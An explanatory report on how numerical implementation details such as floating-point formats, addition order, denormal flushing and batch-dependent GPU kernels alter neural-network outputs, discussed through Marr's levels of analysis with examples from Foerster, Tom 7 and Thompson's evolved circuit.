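# How implementation details change the behaviour of neural networks, and whether levels of analysis are independent

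## What are levels of analysis, and what lies beneath a network's equations?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights by fitting the function to data. Large language models, the networks behind chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in a piece of text and compute a score for every possible next piece. Researchers write such a model as equations over real numbers, but no computer can run those equations exactly. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and adds numbers in a particular order on a particular chip. These are implementation details, features of the running program that the equations usually leave out.

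Engineers mostly ignore the details beneath a network's equations, such as the chip and number format, usually without problems. But changing these details sometimes changes what a model writes, so anyone who wants to explain or check a model by studying its equations needs to know when and why this happens. Decades earlier, cognitive scientists faced a similar problem when they asked how far one can understand what a mind computes without looking at neurons. The best-known answer comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His vocabulary is now common in AI research too.

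### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book on vision, explained the idea with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, the computational level, describes what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference. Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately gives the same total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. These four rules define addition, so addition is the operation the register needs. Mathematicians call the rule about piles associativity, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and it does not always hold in computer arithmetic.

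The algorithmic level concerns how the device gets the answer, including how it represents the numbers and what procedure it applies to them. A register might use ordinary decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a sum exceeds nine. With Roman numerals, it would need a different and clumsier procedure.

The implementational level, the lowest of the three, is the physical system that carries out the algorithm. A child adding with a pencil, working from right to left and carrying, may be following the same algorithm as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also gave the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It played tic-tac-toe using a standard method that cannot lose.

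Marr wrote that these levels are "coupled, but only loosely". An algorithm's task and the hardware it must run on both influence the choice of algorithm, but a wide choice remains at each level, and explaining one level raises issues that are "rather independent of the other two". Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, reads this passage as a claim that scientists could and should consider the levels independently, which is how many people remember it. Marr was more careful. *Vision* (Marr, 1982) closes with a conversation between Marr and an imaginary objector, who asks whether the levels are really independent. Marr's reply begins "Not really". He explains that the computational theory is fairly independent, because the task alone determines it, but the algorithm depends on both the theory and the hardware.

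### Four readings of independence

Part of the trouble is that "the levels are independent" can mean several different things. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- (a) Scientists can study each level separately.
- (b) The same algorithm can run on different hardware. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.
- (c) Once the algorithm is known, the hardware adds nothing to the prediction of behaviour.
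- (d) Hardware does not influence which algorithms come to exist.

This division helps sort evidence, because a finding can count heavily against one claim without affecting another. Marr did not draw it, and other divisions are possible. For example, a chess program that must move within ten seconds runs on both an old laptop and a new one, which is consistent with (b). But the new laptop searches more positions in that time and may pick a different move. Claim (c) therefore fails, because someone who has only the program's code cannot always predict the move.

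Marr's writings touch on all four. He accepted separate study, with the qualification already quoted, and the Tinkertoy machine is an argument for multiple realizability. He plainly rejected (d). He pointed out that a brain can readily use many wires because they can grow individually and in three dimensions, whereas engineers lay them more or less in two, which restricts parallel methods in conventional machines. Marr (1976) gave a neater example in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. The example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The choice of algorithm for computing it depends on the available equipment. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use a serial algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method.

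We have to infer his view of (c). He held that some perceptual phenomena need a mainly physical explanation. His examples were the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb, and our ability to match any colour with a mixture of three primaries, which we have because human eyes have three types of cone cell. If he was right, an account of the visual algorithm alone would not predict everything people see, and (c) is false as a universal claim about vision.

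Digital computers should be different, because engineers build them so that a program need not depend on the machine. Pillow, a critic of Marr's scheme for neuroscience, agrees that separating an algorithm from its hardware is straightforward in digital computers. A language model on a digital chip is therefore an unusually favourable case for (c). If hardware matters to prediction even there, the reason must lie in the steps between the equations and the chip.

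### From text to kernels

Suppose a user types a prompt containing the word "unhappiness". The first program to handle it is the tokenizer, a fixed procedure that cuts text into units called tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that a common tokenizer cuts this word into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identification numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model's equations start only after this step. They take a list of numbers as given, and nothing in them records that the word could have been cut in other places. (Whether this makes the tokenizer an implementation detail is disputed.)

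The model then looks up each identification number in a table and retrieves a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand values that training has adjusted to represent some of the token's meaning. In the network's equations, each value is a real number with unlimited decimal places, but the computer typically stores it in 16 bits. Those bits allow at most 65,536 different patterns, so the stored value is nearly always an approximation.

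A series of attention blocks processes the vectors and mixes information from earlier text into each one. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Most of the arithmetic in these blocks is matrix multiplication. Each number in the product of two matrices A and B is a sum,

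c_ij = a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + … + a_iK·b_Kj,

where K may be in the thousands. The formula does not fix the order in which to add the K terms, because for real numbers the order makes no difference. A machine has to add them in some order all the same.

The kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, makes that decision. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many cores working at the same time, and a good kernel keeps all of them busy. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of summing 100 numbers. One core can add all 100, or five cores can add 20 each and the kernel then combines the five subtotals. Which is faster depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together. A large batch has enough separate sums to give every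 core its own, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several. The number of other people's prompts in the batch can therefore change how the machine groups its additions for a given prompt, even though the equations for that prompt contain no term for the others.

Different programs also implement the same model differently. Companies often use one program to train a model and another, tuned for speed, to generate text from it. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, describe two such programs as "mathematically identical" but observe that their outputs differ numerically.

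### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

This matters because computer addition can differ from exact addition. Computers use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits (the fraction) and an exponent that places the point, so the format can represent both very large and very small values.

Thinking Machines explains the loss of precision with a decimal format that keeps three digits. The format can store 1230 as 1.23 × 10³ and 23.4 as 2.34 × 10¹, but their exact sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the machine rounds it to 1250. The size of the error can depend on the order in which numbers are added. A cash register that worked this way would break Marr's rule about piles. Goods priced at 1000, 4 and 4 should total 1008. If the cashier enters them in that order, the register gives 1000, because each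 4 is lost in rounding. If the two cheap items are added together first, it gives 1010.

Real computers keep more digits and have the same problem. In the programming language Python,

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0, whereas 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1.

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros. Near 1e20, Python's standard 64-bit format can represent only every 16,384th whole number, so adding 0.1 changes nothing and the subtraction leaves zero. In the second version, the two huge numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines took four numbers between 1e-10 and 1 together with their negatives, so that the exact total was zero. They shuffled the eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up each time, and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

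Language models mostly use shorter formats, which round more coarsely. Most research on the subject covers three formats. The number in each format's name is its length in bits, and the B in BF16 stands for "brain", after Google Brain, the research group where the format originated.

| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Fraction bits | 23 | 10 | 7 |
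| Largest value | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 6.6 × 10⁴ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Smallest positive value at full precision | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Next number above 1 | about 1.00000012 | about 1.00098 | about 1.0078 |
| 1.00012 becomes | 1.00012004… | 1 | 1 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per number but divide them differently between range and precision. BF16 has the full range of FP32, so it can represent very large and very small values, which made it the usual choice for training large models. It is less precise than FP16, with 128 steps between 1 and 2 where FP16 has 1,024. But FP16 has a smaller range, and any value much above 65,000 overflows.

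Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which the order of addition affects the result in BF16 but not in FP32. When 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 are added in FP32, the two orders they compare give an identical result, about 1.0043. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of the step from 1 to 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 0.0016 + 1 gives 1, because 0.0016 is less than half a step, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. Order can also matter in FP32. For 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, it changes the last binary digits of the result in both formats.

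### From the chip to the chosen token

The chip itself also affects the results. Thinking Machines notes that a multiplication that gives the same result every time on one GPU may give a different one on another model of GPU or under another version of the software. Large models also often run on several GPUs, with each matrix divided among them, so the number of GPUs affects how the partial sums are combined.

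After the last block, one more matrix multiplication turns the final vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Vocabularies are large, from about 32,000 to 152,000 tokens in the models that Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, examined. The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the highest score. In symbols,

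z_t = f_θ(x, y_<t), y_t = argmax_v z_t(v),

where x is the prompt, y_<t the tokens already written, θ the weights and z_t(v) the logit of token v at step t. Read literally, the same prompt and the same weights always give the same text. But in floating-point arithmetic, as Du and colleagues point out, z_t depends also on the number format, the number of GPUs that share the work and the type of GPU. A fuller equation would carry another argument, c, for the whole configuration.

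Usually c makes no visible difference, because the leading token is far ahead. If the gap between the two highest logits is Δ, and a change of configuration shifts the leader by δ₁ and the runner-up by δ₂, then the runner-up overtakes only when δ₂ − δ₁ is greater than Δ. Until the maximum is chosen, rounding errors only make numbers slightly wrong, but that choice can turn a slightly wrong number into a different token. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so everything after it may change too.

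A coarse format can also round the top two logits to the same number. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 19.98 both become 20. The software then has to break the tie by some convention, such as taking the token with the lower ID. FP16 has steps of about 0.016 in this range and keeps the two logits distinct. Du and colleagues examined 59 mathematics prompts on which the small model TinyLlama wrote different text in BF16 and FP16. In 30 of them, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the point where the texts diverged. In comparable prompts where the two formats agreed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 5.9.

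So the equations predict most tokens well, but they are less reliable when the top candidates are nearly tied. Reading (c) depends on how often these near-ties occur and whether they affect anything important, which we can't determine from the arithmetic alone.

### Where authors draw the implementational level

Researchers who apply Marr's scheme to AI put the boundary of the implementational level in different places, so they do not all assign everything just described, from number format to chip, to that level.

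Many researchers treat the network's own parts as the lowest level of analysis. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places weights, units and the circuits they form at this implementational level, by analogy with neurons in a brain. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) places neurons, layers and attention heads there too, and *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) adds patterns of weights and activations. Researchers who use the term this way hardly discuss the processor. This usage suits those who want to borrow methods from neuroscience, as the first two papers recommend.

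*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) analyses two systems and places the network architecture at a different level in each. The first is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games by estimating the future reward of each possible move. Its learning rule is the algorithm, and the implementational level holds the network architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the other training settings. The second is a convolutional network, the kind of image-processing network that DQN itself contains. Here the architecture is the algorithm, and the implementational questions are whether to run it on an ordinary processor or a GPU and how to fit it into memory. The two classifications are compatible because the same component can be the implementation of a larger system and have an implementation of its own. Hamrick and Mohamed say that other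 classifications are possible and welcome disagreement.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, lists Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand as examples of implementation. Keller and Eisenmann describe the substrate of a language model as computer hardware made of logic gates, but later assign the study of individual artificial neurons to the implementational level. They also count circuits as algorithmic, whereas Ku and colleagues count them as implementational.

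One response is to add a level. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) inserts "computational architecture", the organization of processors and memory, between the algorithm and the physical technology. Marr's 1976 paper had already done something similar, with four levels that separated mechanisms such as adders and memories from the hardware that realizes them. Kernels would fit easily in that extra level. Ku and colleagues instead concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

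This report uses "implementational" in the narrower sense, to mean what lies beneath a network's equations: number format, order of addition, kernel, batch size and chip. Weights, architecture and the operations that connect them count as the algorithm, because the equations describe them. If weights counted as implementation, the question of independence would have a trivial answer, since different weights make a different model. The question becomes interesting only when the equations stay fixed and something beneath them changes. The narrower sense also matches what researchers produce when they explain a network from the inside. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, in which the nodes are components such as attention layers or learned features and the edges are the flow of information. The definition does not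 mention kernels or number formats.

The narrow usage also has a problem. Marr put the choice between decimal, binary and Roman numerals at the algorithmic level, and BF16 is a way of writing numbers. Someone who follows him strictly could therefore put the number format at that level, and perhaps the order of addition too. Reading (c) would then be much easier to defend, because little would be left at the hardware level. But the "algorithm" would no longer be the one researchers publish, and two servers with the same weights in different formats would be running different algorithms.

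## Can a network compute with rounding errors?

So far this report has treated rounding as a nuisance, because a small error occasionally changes the choice between two nearly tied tokens. A network can also use rounding to compute. The clearest demonstration involves a type of network that can, in theory, do very little.

### Why linear layers collapse into one

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, called biases. Researchers call this a linear layer. Between linear layers the network applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without activation functions, extra layers add nothing. Two linear layers in a row compute

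W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is a single linear layer with the matrix W₂W₁ and the bias W₂b₁ + b₂. Repeating the step merges any number of layers into one.

One linear layer cannot compute some logical operations, such as NOR, which is 1 when both inputs are 0 and is 0 otherwise. Every linear function f of two inputs satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), and NOR would require 1 + 0 = 0 + 0.

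The proof that layers merge relies on multiplying out brackets and regrouping sums. Neither step holds exactly in floating-point arithmetic, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a running network. For most numbers the error is tiny, but very close to zero it can be as large as the numbers themselves.

### Underflow and denormal numbers

The smallest positive FP32 number with full precision, here called min, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The next number up is only 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger, so the gap between 0 and min is about 8.4 million times as wide as the gap just above min. A result that falls between 0 and min underflows. Some systems replace it with zero, which is called flush-to-zero. Others use denormal (or subnormal) numbers, which fill the gap with values spaced 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart. Denormals have fewer significant digits than normal numbers, and some hardware handles them slowly, which is one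 reason programmers switch them off.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), a blog post by the researcher Jakob Foerster, gives an example of what flushing does to addition. Let a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min and c = min. The exact total is 1.9 min. With flush-to-zero,

(a + b) + c = 0 + min = min, because a + b = 0.9 min becomes 0,

a + (b + c) = 2.5 min + 0 = 2.5 min, because b + c = −0.6 min becomes 0.

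Both answers are wrong, and one is two and a half times the other. With denormals switched on, the machine can store 0.9 min and −0.6 min almost exactly, so both orders give about 1.9 min.

In effect, flush-to-zero passes the result of each operation through the function

φ(u) = u if |u| ≥ min, and 0 otherwise.

This is not linear, so it can serve as an activation function. It can also implement logic. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ can each be 0, for false, or min, for true, and the machine computes (x₁ + x₂) − 1.2 min. If both inputs are false, the result is −1.2 min. If one is true, the result is −0.2 min, which becomes 0. If both are true, the result is 0.8 min, which also becomes 0. The output is nonzero only when both inputs are false, so this sum is a NOR gate, and NOR gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit. With denormals on, the same calculation gives −1.2, −0.2, −0.2 and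 0.8 min, which is a linear function of the inputs.

### The OpenAI experiment

Foerster tested whether a network could be trained to use this effect. He built a network with about 670,000 parameters in three linear layers, with 512 units in each of the two hidden layers and no activation functions. He trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits.

To bring the numbers into the underflow range, he divided the output of the first layer by 2¹²⁵, divided the later biases by the same factor, and multiplied the final output by 2¹²⁵. These scalings cancel in exact arithmetic, but in FP32 dividing by 2¹²⁵ makes every value between −0.5 and 0.5 smaller in magnitude than min.

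Whether small values became zero depended on the software. Foerster used TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, whose developers had compiled its own operations with denormals off. The matrix multiplications ran in cuBLAS, a library from the chipmaker Nvidia, which had denormals on by default. Small values therefore became zero in the divisions and bias additions but not in the matrix multiplications.

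Backpropagation, the usual training method, is of little help here. It applies the chain rule of calculus to the formula for each operation to calculate how a change in each weight would affect the network's error. By formula, the derivative of u + b with respect to u is 1, even if the machine has just flushed the sum to zero. Backpropagation therefore calculates gradients for the linear network that the formulas describe, rather than for the function that the machine computes.

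*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that a floating-point network can produce almost any desired outputs while the procedure behind backpropagation returns almost any independently chosen gradients, including zero for every input. The theorem covers gradients with respect to the network's input. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but the same chain of local formulas produces both.

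Foerster instead used evolution strategies, a method that needs no derivatives. It adds random noise to all the weights, runs the altered network, records its score, and repeats this many times. It then moves the weights towards the variants that scored well. A common version estimates the direction of improvement as

g ≈ (1/nσ) Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ,

where θ is the current set of weights, εᵢ is the i-th of n random perturbations, σ sets their size and F is the measured score. Because F comes from running the network, it includes whatever flushing does.

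With backpropagation, the linear network classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly. With evolution strategies and activations in the underflow range, it classified over 99% of the training images and 96.7% of the test images correctly.

OpenAI attributes the improvement to the nonlinearity of FP32 near zero. However, the comparison changes both the training method and the size of the activations, and Foerster did not report how evolution strategies performed on the same network with activations of ordinary size, which would have separated the two. His explanation is still probably right. No training method can make an exactly linear network beat the best linear classifier, and 94% on the training images is probably close to that limit, because backpropagation is generally good at fitting linear classifiers. An exactly linear network is therefore unlikely to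 reach over 99%. The size of the effect is less certain, because the control is missing and the post gives only one figure for each method.

If the trained network's nonlinearity comes from flushing denormals to zero, it should fail on a system that handles them differently. With denormals enabled throughout, the three layers would be almost exactly equivalent to one linear layer. The network's accuracy might well be below 92%, because evolution strategies chose its weights with flushing on. The same should happen in 64-bit arithmetic, where underflow begins only at about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The network could not run at all in FP16, because 2¹²⁵ is far beyond the largest number in that format. Foerster did not report any of these tests, but the predictions follow directly from the arithmetic.

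This is a very clear counterexample to reading (c). Someone who had only the equations and the weights would predict a linear classifier, and would be wrong about many of the images. It is not a counterexample to reading (b), multiple realizability, because any machine, whatever it is made of, will reproduce the network exactly if it copies the rules for rounding and flushing at every operation.

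### Rounding in numbers of ordinary size

A network can compute in this way with just ordinary rounding, which turned (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 into 0 in Python. It does not need numbers near 10⁻³⁸.

The same trick gives a tiny but complete network. Let the first layer compute h = x + 1024 and the second compute y = h − 1024, with every result rounded to the format in use. In exact arithmetic, y = x. But between 1024 and 2048, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 1 apart, so the first layer rounds x to a whole number. The gap is 8 in BF16 and about 0.00012 in FP32. For x between 0 and 1, the outputs are as follows.

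| Arithmetic | x = 0.2 | x = 0.4 | x = 0.6 | x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| FP32 | 0.19995 | 0.40002 | 0.59998 | 0.80005 |
| FP16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BF16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same weights, the network roughly copies its input in FP32, always outputs zero in BF16, and in FP16 is a step function that switches from 0 to 1 just above x = 0.5. Some of the earliest neural networks used step functions as their activation functions, so the FP16 version provides the nonlinearity that a deep network needs, using only an addition and a subtraction.

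*GradIEEEnt half decent* (Tom 7, 2023) used this kind of rounding to build nonlinear functions from operations that are linear in exact arithmetic, and made working programs from them. Tom 7 is the pen name of the computer scientist Tom Murphy VII, who presented the paper at SIGBOVIK, a conference for elaborate jokes about computer science. A blog post about the project, *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic*, explains that Murphy trained a neural network whose activation function was mathematically linear and got all its nonlinearity from rounding. His method is less fragile than Foerster's in one respect, because it does not depend on how a system treats denormals. It still depends on the number format, and software that simplified x + 1024 − 1024 to x before running the program would remove the effect.

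### What can floating-point networks represent?

These examples leave open which functions a network can compute using rounding errors. Mathematicians have long known that, with exact real numbers, a network with one hidden layer and almost any non-polynomial activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. Linear networks can't do this, for the reason given above.

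Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, showed that rounding does not spoil this result for networks with ReLU or step activations. Such networks can still approximate continuous functions, up to the unavoidable error of rounding the output. Under mild conditions, they can also memorize any n examples with a number of parameters proportional to n, as in the classical theory.

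Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, found that rounding can also help. They proved that for any function of inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network exactly computes the function's values rounded to the nearest floating-point numbers. This is possible because a number format contains only finitely many inputs between −1 and 1. The theorem holds for most common activation functions, and also for the identity function, σ(x) = x, which amounts to having no activation function.

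The proof builds the network in stages. First, rounding errors map all inputs below a chosen threshold to one value and all inputs above it to another, much as the FP16 network in the table does at 0.5. Combinations of thresholds then pick out boxes of inputs, combinations of boxes pick out arbitrary sets, and a weighted sum over sets gives the desired function. The resulting network is essentially a huge lookup table, so nobody would build it for a practical task.

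Hwang and colleagues also proved a corollary about programs in general. Suppose a program takes finite floating-point numbers, always halts, and returns finite or infinite ones. Even if it contains loops, conditions and any other operations, a second program consisting only of additions, multiplications and constants, executed once from top to bottom, gives the same output for every input. With exact arithmetic, the second program could only compute polynomials.

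The 2025 theorem assumed that the machine adds numbers from left to right, but GPUs often add them in other orders. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*. For any fixed order of addition, networks with the identity activation can represent every function over nearly the whole range of the format, and four layers are enough. The weights may depend on the order, so the theorem does not guarantee that one set of weights will work for every order.

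They also found activation functions that fail. A network with a correctly rounded cosine cannot give different outputs for 0 and the smallest positive number if it must also accept fairly large inputs (up to about 67 million in FP32). The cosine is almost flat near zero, so it rounds to 1 for both inputs unless a large weight first separates them, and a weight that large makes the largest inputs overflow. The cosine therefore works as an activation function in exact arithmetic but not for exact representation in floating point, while the opposite is true of the identity. The failure hardly matters in practice, since few tasks require a network to distinguish 0 from 10⁻⁴⁵.

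Rounding also changes what transformers, the type of network behind language models, can compute. In exact arithmetic, shuffling the input tokens of a transformer without positional encoding (extra numbers that mark each token's position) only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, proved that floating-point transformers can represent some functions that break this rule, even without positional encoding. They can also represent every function that obeys the rule when the input is short enough, but not when it is long.

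These theorems all prove that suitable weights exist, but not that any training method would find them. Training did find such weights for Foerster's and Murphy's networks, though in both cases someone had arranged for rounding to be useful.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Twenty years before Foerster's experiment, Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used a search method to produce a circuit that exploited hardware effects designers normally leave out of their models. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the work, which used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells users can rewire by loading new settings. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip,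 with no clock and no external components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the slower tone repeats once per millisecond, so the circuit had no obvious way to measure time.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm that started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a configuration of the 100 cells. The algorithm loaded each configuration onto the real chip, played it five bursts of each tone and measured the output voltage. It then recombined and mutated the better-performing strings to produce the next generation. The best early circuits copied the input to the output. By generation 2550 the circuits produced waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", and from around generation 4100 the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. The run took two to three weeks.

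To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could at constant values without affecting performance, which left 32 cells. A few of these had no connected path through which they could influence the output, yet performance fell when he fixed them. The drop was severe for one cell whose output none of its neighbours used, though two active connections did pass through it. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. A logic diagram of the chip leaves out both, so no one could have predicted the circuit's behaviour from it.

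He then loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best scored about 7% lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Changing regions therefore had a real but fairly mild effect. Thompson did not test a second chip in this paper. The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the run, but at 43.0°C and 23.5°C its output was no longer steady for one of the two tones.

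Both experiments used a search that scored candidates by running them. Such a search can exploit any effect that reliably improves the score, whether or not the designer's model includes it. Thompson's circuit relied on analogue physics that varies across the chip, whereas flush-to-zero is a fixed digital rule that another machine can copy perfectly. As a remedy, Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well. The equivalent for a network would be to train it under several number formats and denormal settings.

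### Do ordinary networks do this?

Large networks trained by backpropagation, as nearly all are, probably make little use of rounding. The gradients don't account for it, as Foerster's case shows. The networks also have nonlinear activation functions already, so rounding would add little, and their activations are normally far from 10⁻³⁸.

There is little direct evidence on this question. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a study of network design, reports retraining a set of networks entirely in 32-bit arithmetic and concludes that rounding error "behaves somewhat like uniformly random noise". If that holds generally, it is evidence that networks do not compute with rounding errors, because errors that act like noise cannot support a reliable calculation. But the finding concerns overall performance, so a few units that depended on rounding could easily go unnoticed.

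A network could also come to use rounding errors in two ways. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error measured by running the real, rounded network, so the weights may adapt to rounding errors that recur in the same form. Developers also compare finished versions of a model and keep the one that performs best, which is a weak form of the selection that Thompson used. This selection probably has little effect, because it involves a handful of candidates instead of thousands of generations.

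No published study appears to show a network trained by ordinary gradient descent that relies on rounding for useful computation, but few researchers seem to have looked. A simple test would be to run a trained network in more precise arithmetic than its developers used for training. More precision should normally leave accuracy about the same or improve it slightly, so a clear fall in accuracy would suggest that rounding had contributed to the network's performance.

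## Why does the same model answer the same prompt differently?

Chat programs normally pick each token at random, with chances that follow the model's probabilities, so two different answers to one question are no surprise. People who want repeatable answers set the temperature, T, to zero. Temperature enters the formula that turns logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ_w exp(z(w)/T).

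If the top two logits are 20 and 19, the top token is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software switches to greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. This removes the random sampling, so the same prompt should in theory give the same output, as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) notes.

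In practice, setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a model answer the same prompt the same way. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT wrote different programs for the same task at temperature 0, and called the reason "still controversial".

### Racing threads or changing batches?

The usual explanation combined rounding with parallel computing. In some kernels, each GPU core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"). The order in which cores finish varies from run to run, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounded result.

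In a September 2025 essay for Thinking Machines, Horace He argued that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models, because rounding matters but the race between cores doesn't. In the essay's test, multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits every time. A typical forward pass, which calculates the logits from the input tokens, contains no atomic adds, because kernels can combine subtotals in a fixed order with little loss of speed. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore give the same answers.

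But a user controls only one of those requests. The server processes it in a batch with other people's, and most fast kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that the result for one request can depend on the others. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of numbers by a large matrix, then multiplied the same row again as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. This is an extreme case because the running totals could approach a billion, and neighbouring FP32 numbers of that size are 64 apart. Each version still gave the same result every time it ran.

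The differences arise because a kernel may split each sum among several cores when the batch is small but not when it is large. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give a formal definition of the property that such kernels lack. A kernel F is batch-invariant if

x_i = x′_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j

for any two batches X and X′, of any sizes n and m, and for any positions i and j. Most standard kernels satisfy only a weaker condition, position invariance. As long as the shape of the batch stays the same, a request gets the same result in any position.

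Modern servers add new requests to the batch and remove finished ones between tokens, so the batch size can change several times during a single answer. These changes depend on how busy the server is and look random to the user.

### Where the order of addition changes

The problem comes from operations that add many numbers together, and rarely from those that treat each number separately. A language model has three main kinds of summing operation.

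Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides every value by the square root of the average squared value, so it has to add up thousands of squares. When the batch contains only a few tokens, a fast kernel splits each sum into parts.

For matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and usually gives each tile to one core, which does all the additions for it. A 1024 × 1024 output cut into 128 × 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, which would leave 50 of the 114 cores idle on each Nvidia H100 chip that Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used in *LLM-42*. Split-K uses more of the cores by dividing the K terms of each sum among several of them and then combining their subtotals. Batch size affects the number of rows in the output, which affects the number of tiles and therefore whether splitting is worthwhile. A small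 batch may also require a different hardware instruction, which adds numbers in a different order.

Attention compares each new token with the earlier ones and takes a weighted sum of their stored values, which the server keeps in memory (the KV cache). While the model is writing, each request has just one new token, so only the list of earlier tokens is long enough to divide, which is called split-KV. Kernels commonly choose the number of pieces that will fill the chip, so the number depends on the batch. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so the list is divided in the same places however busy the server is. For example, with a fixed size of 256, a list of 1,000 tokens becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas a conventional kernel using four pieces would make them 250 each.

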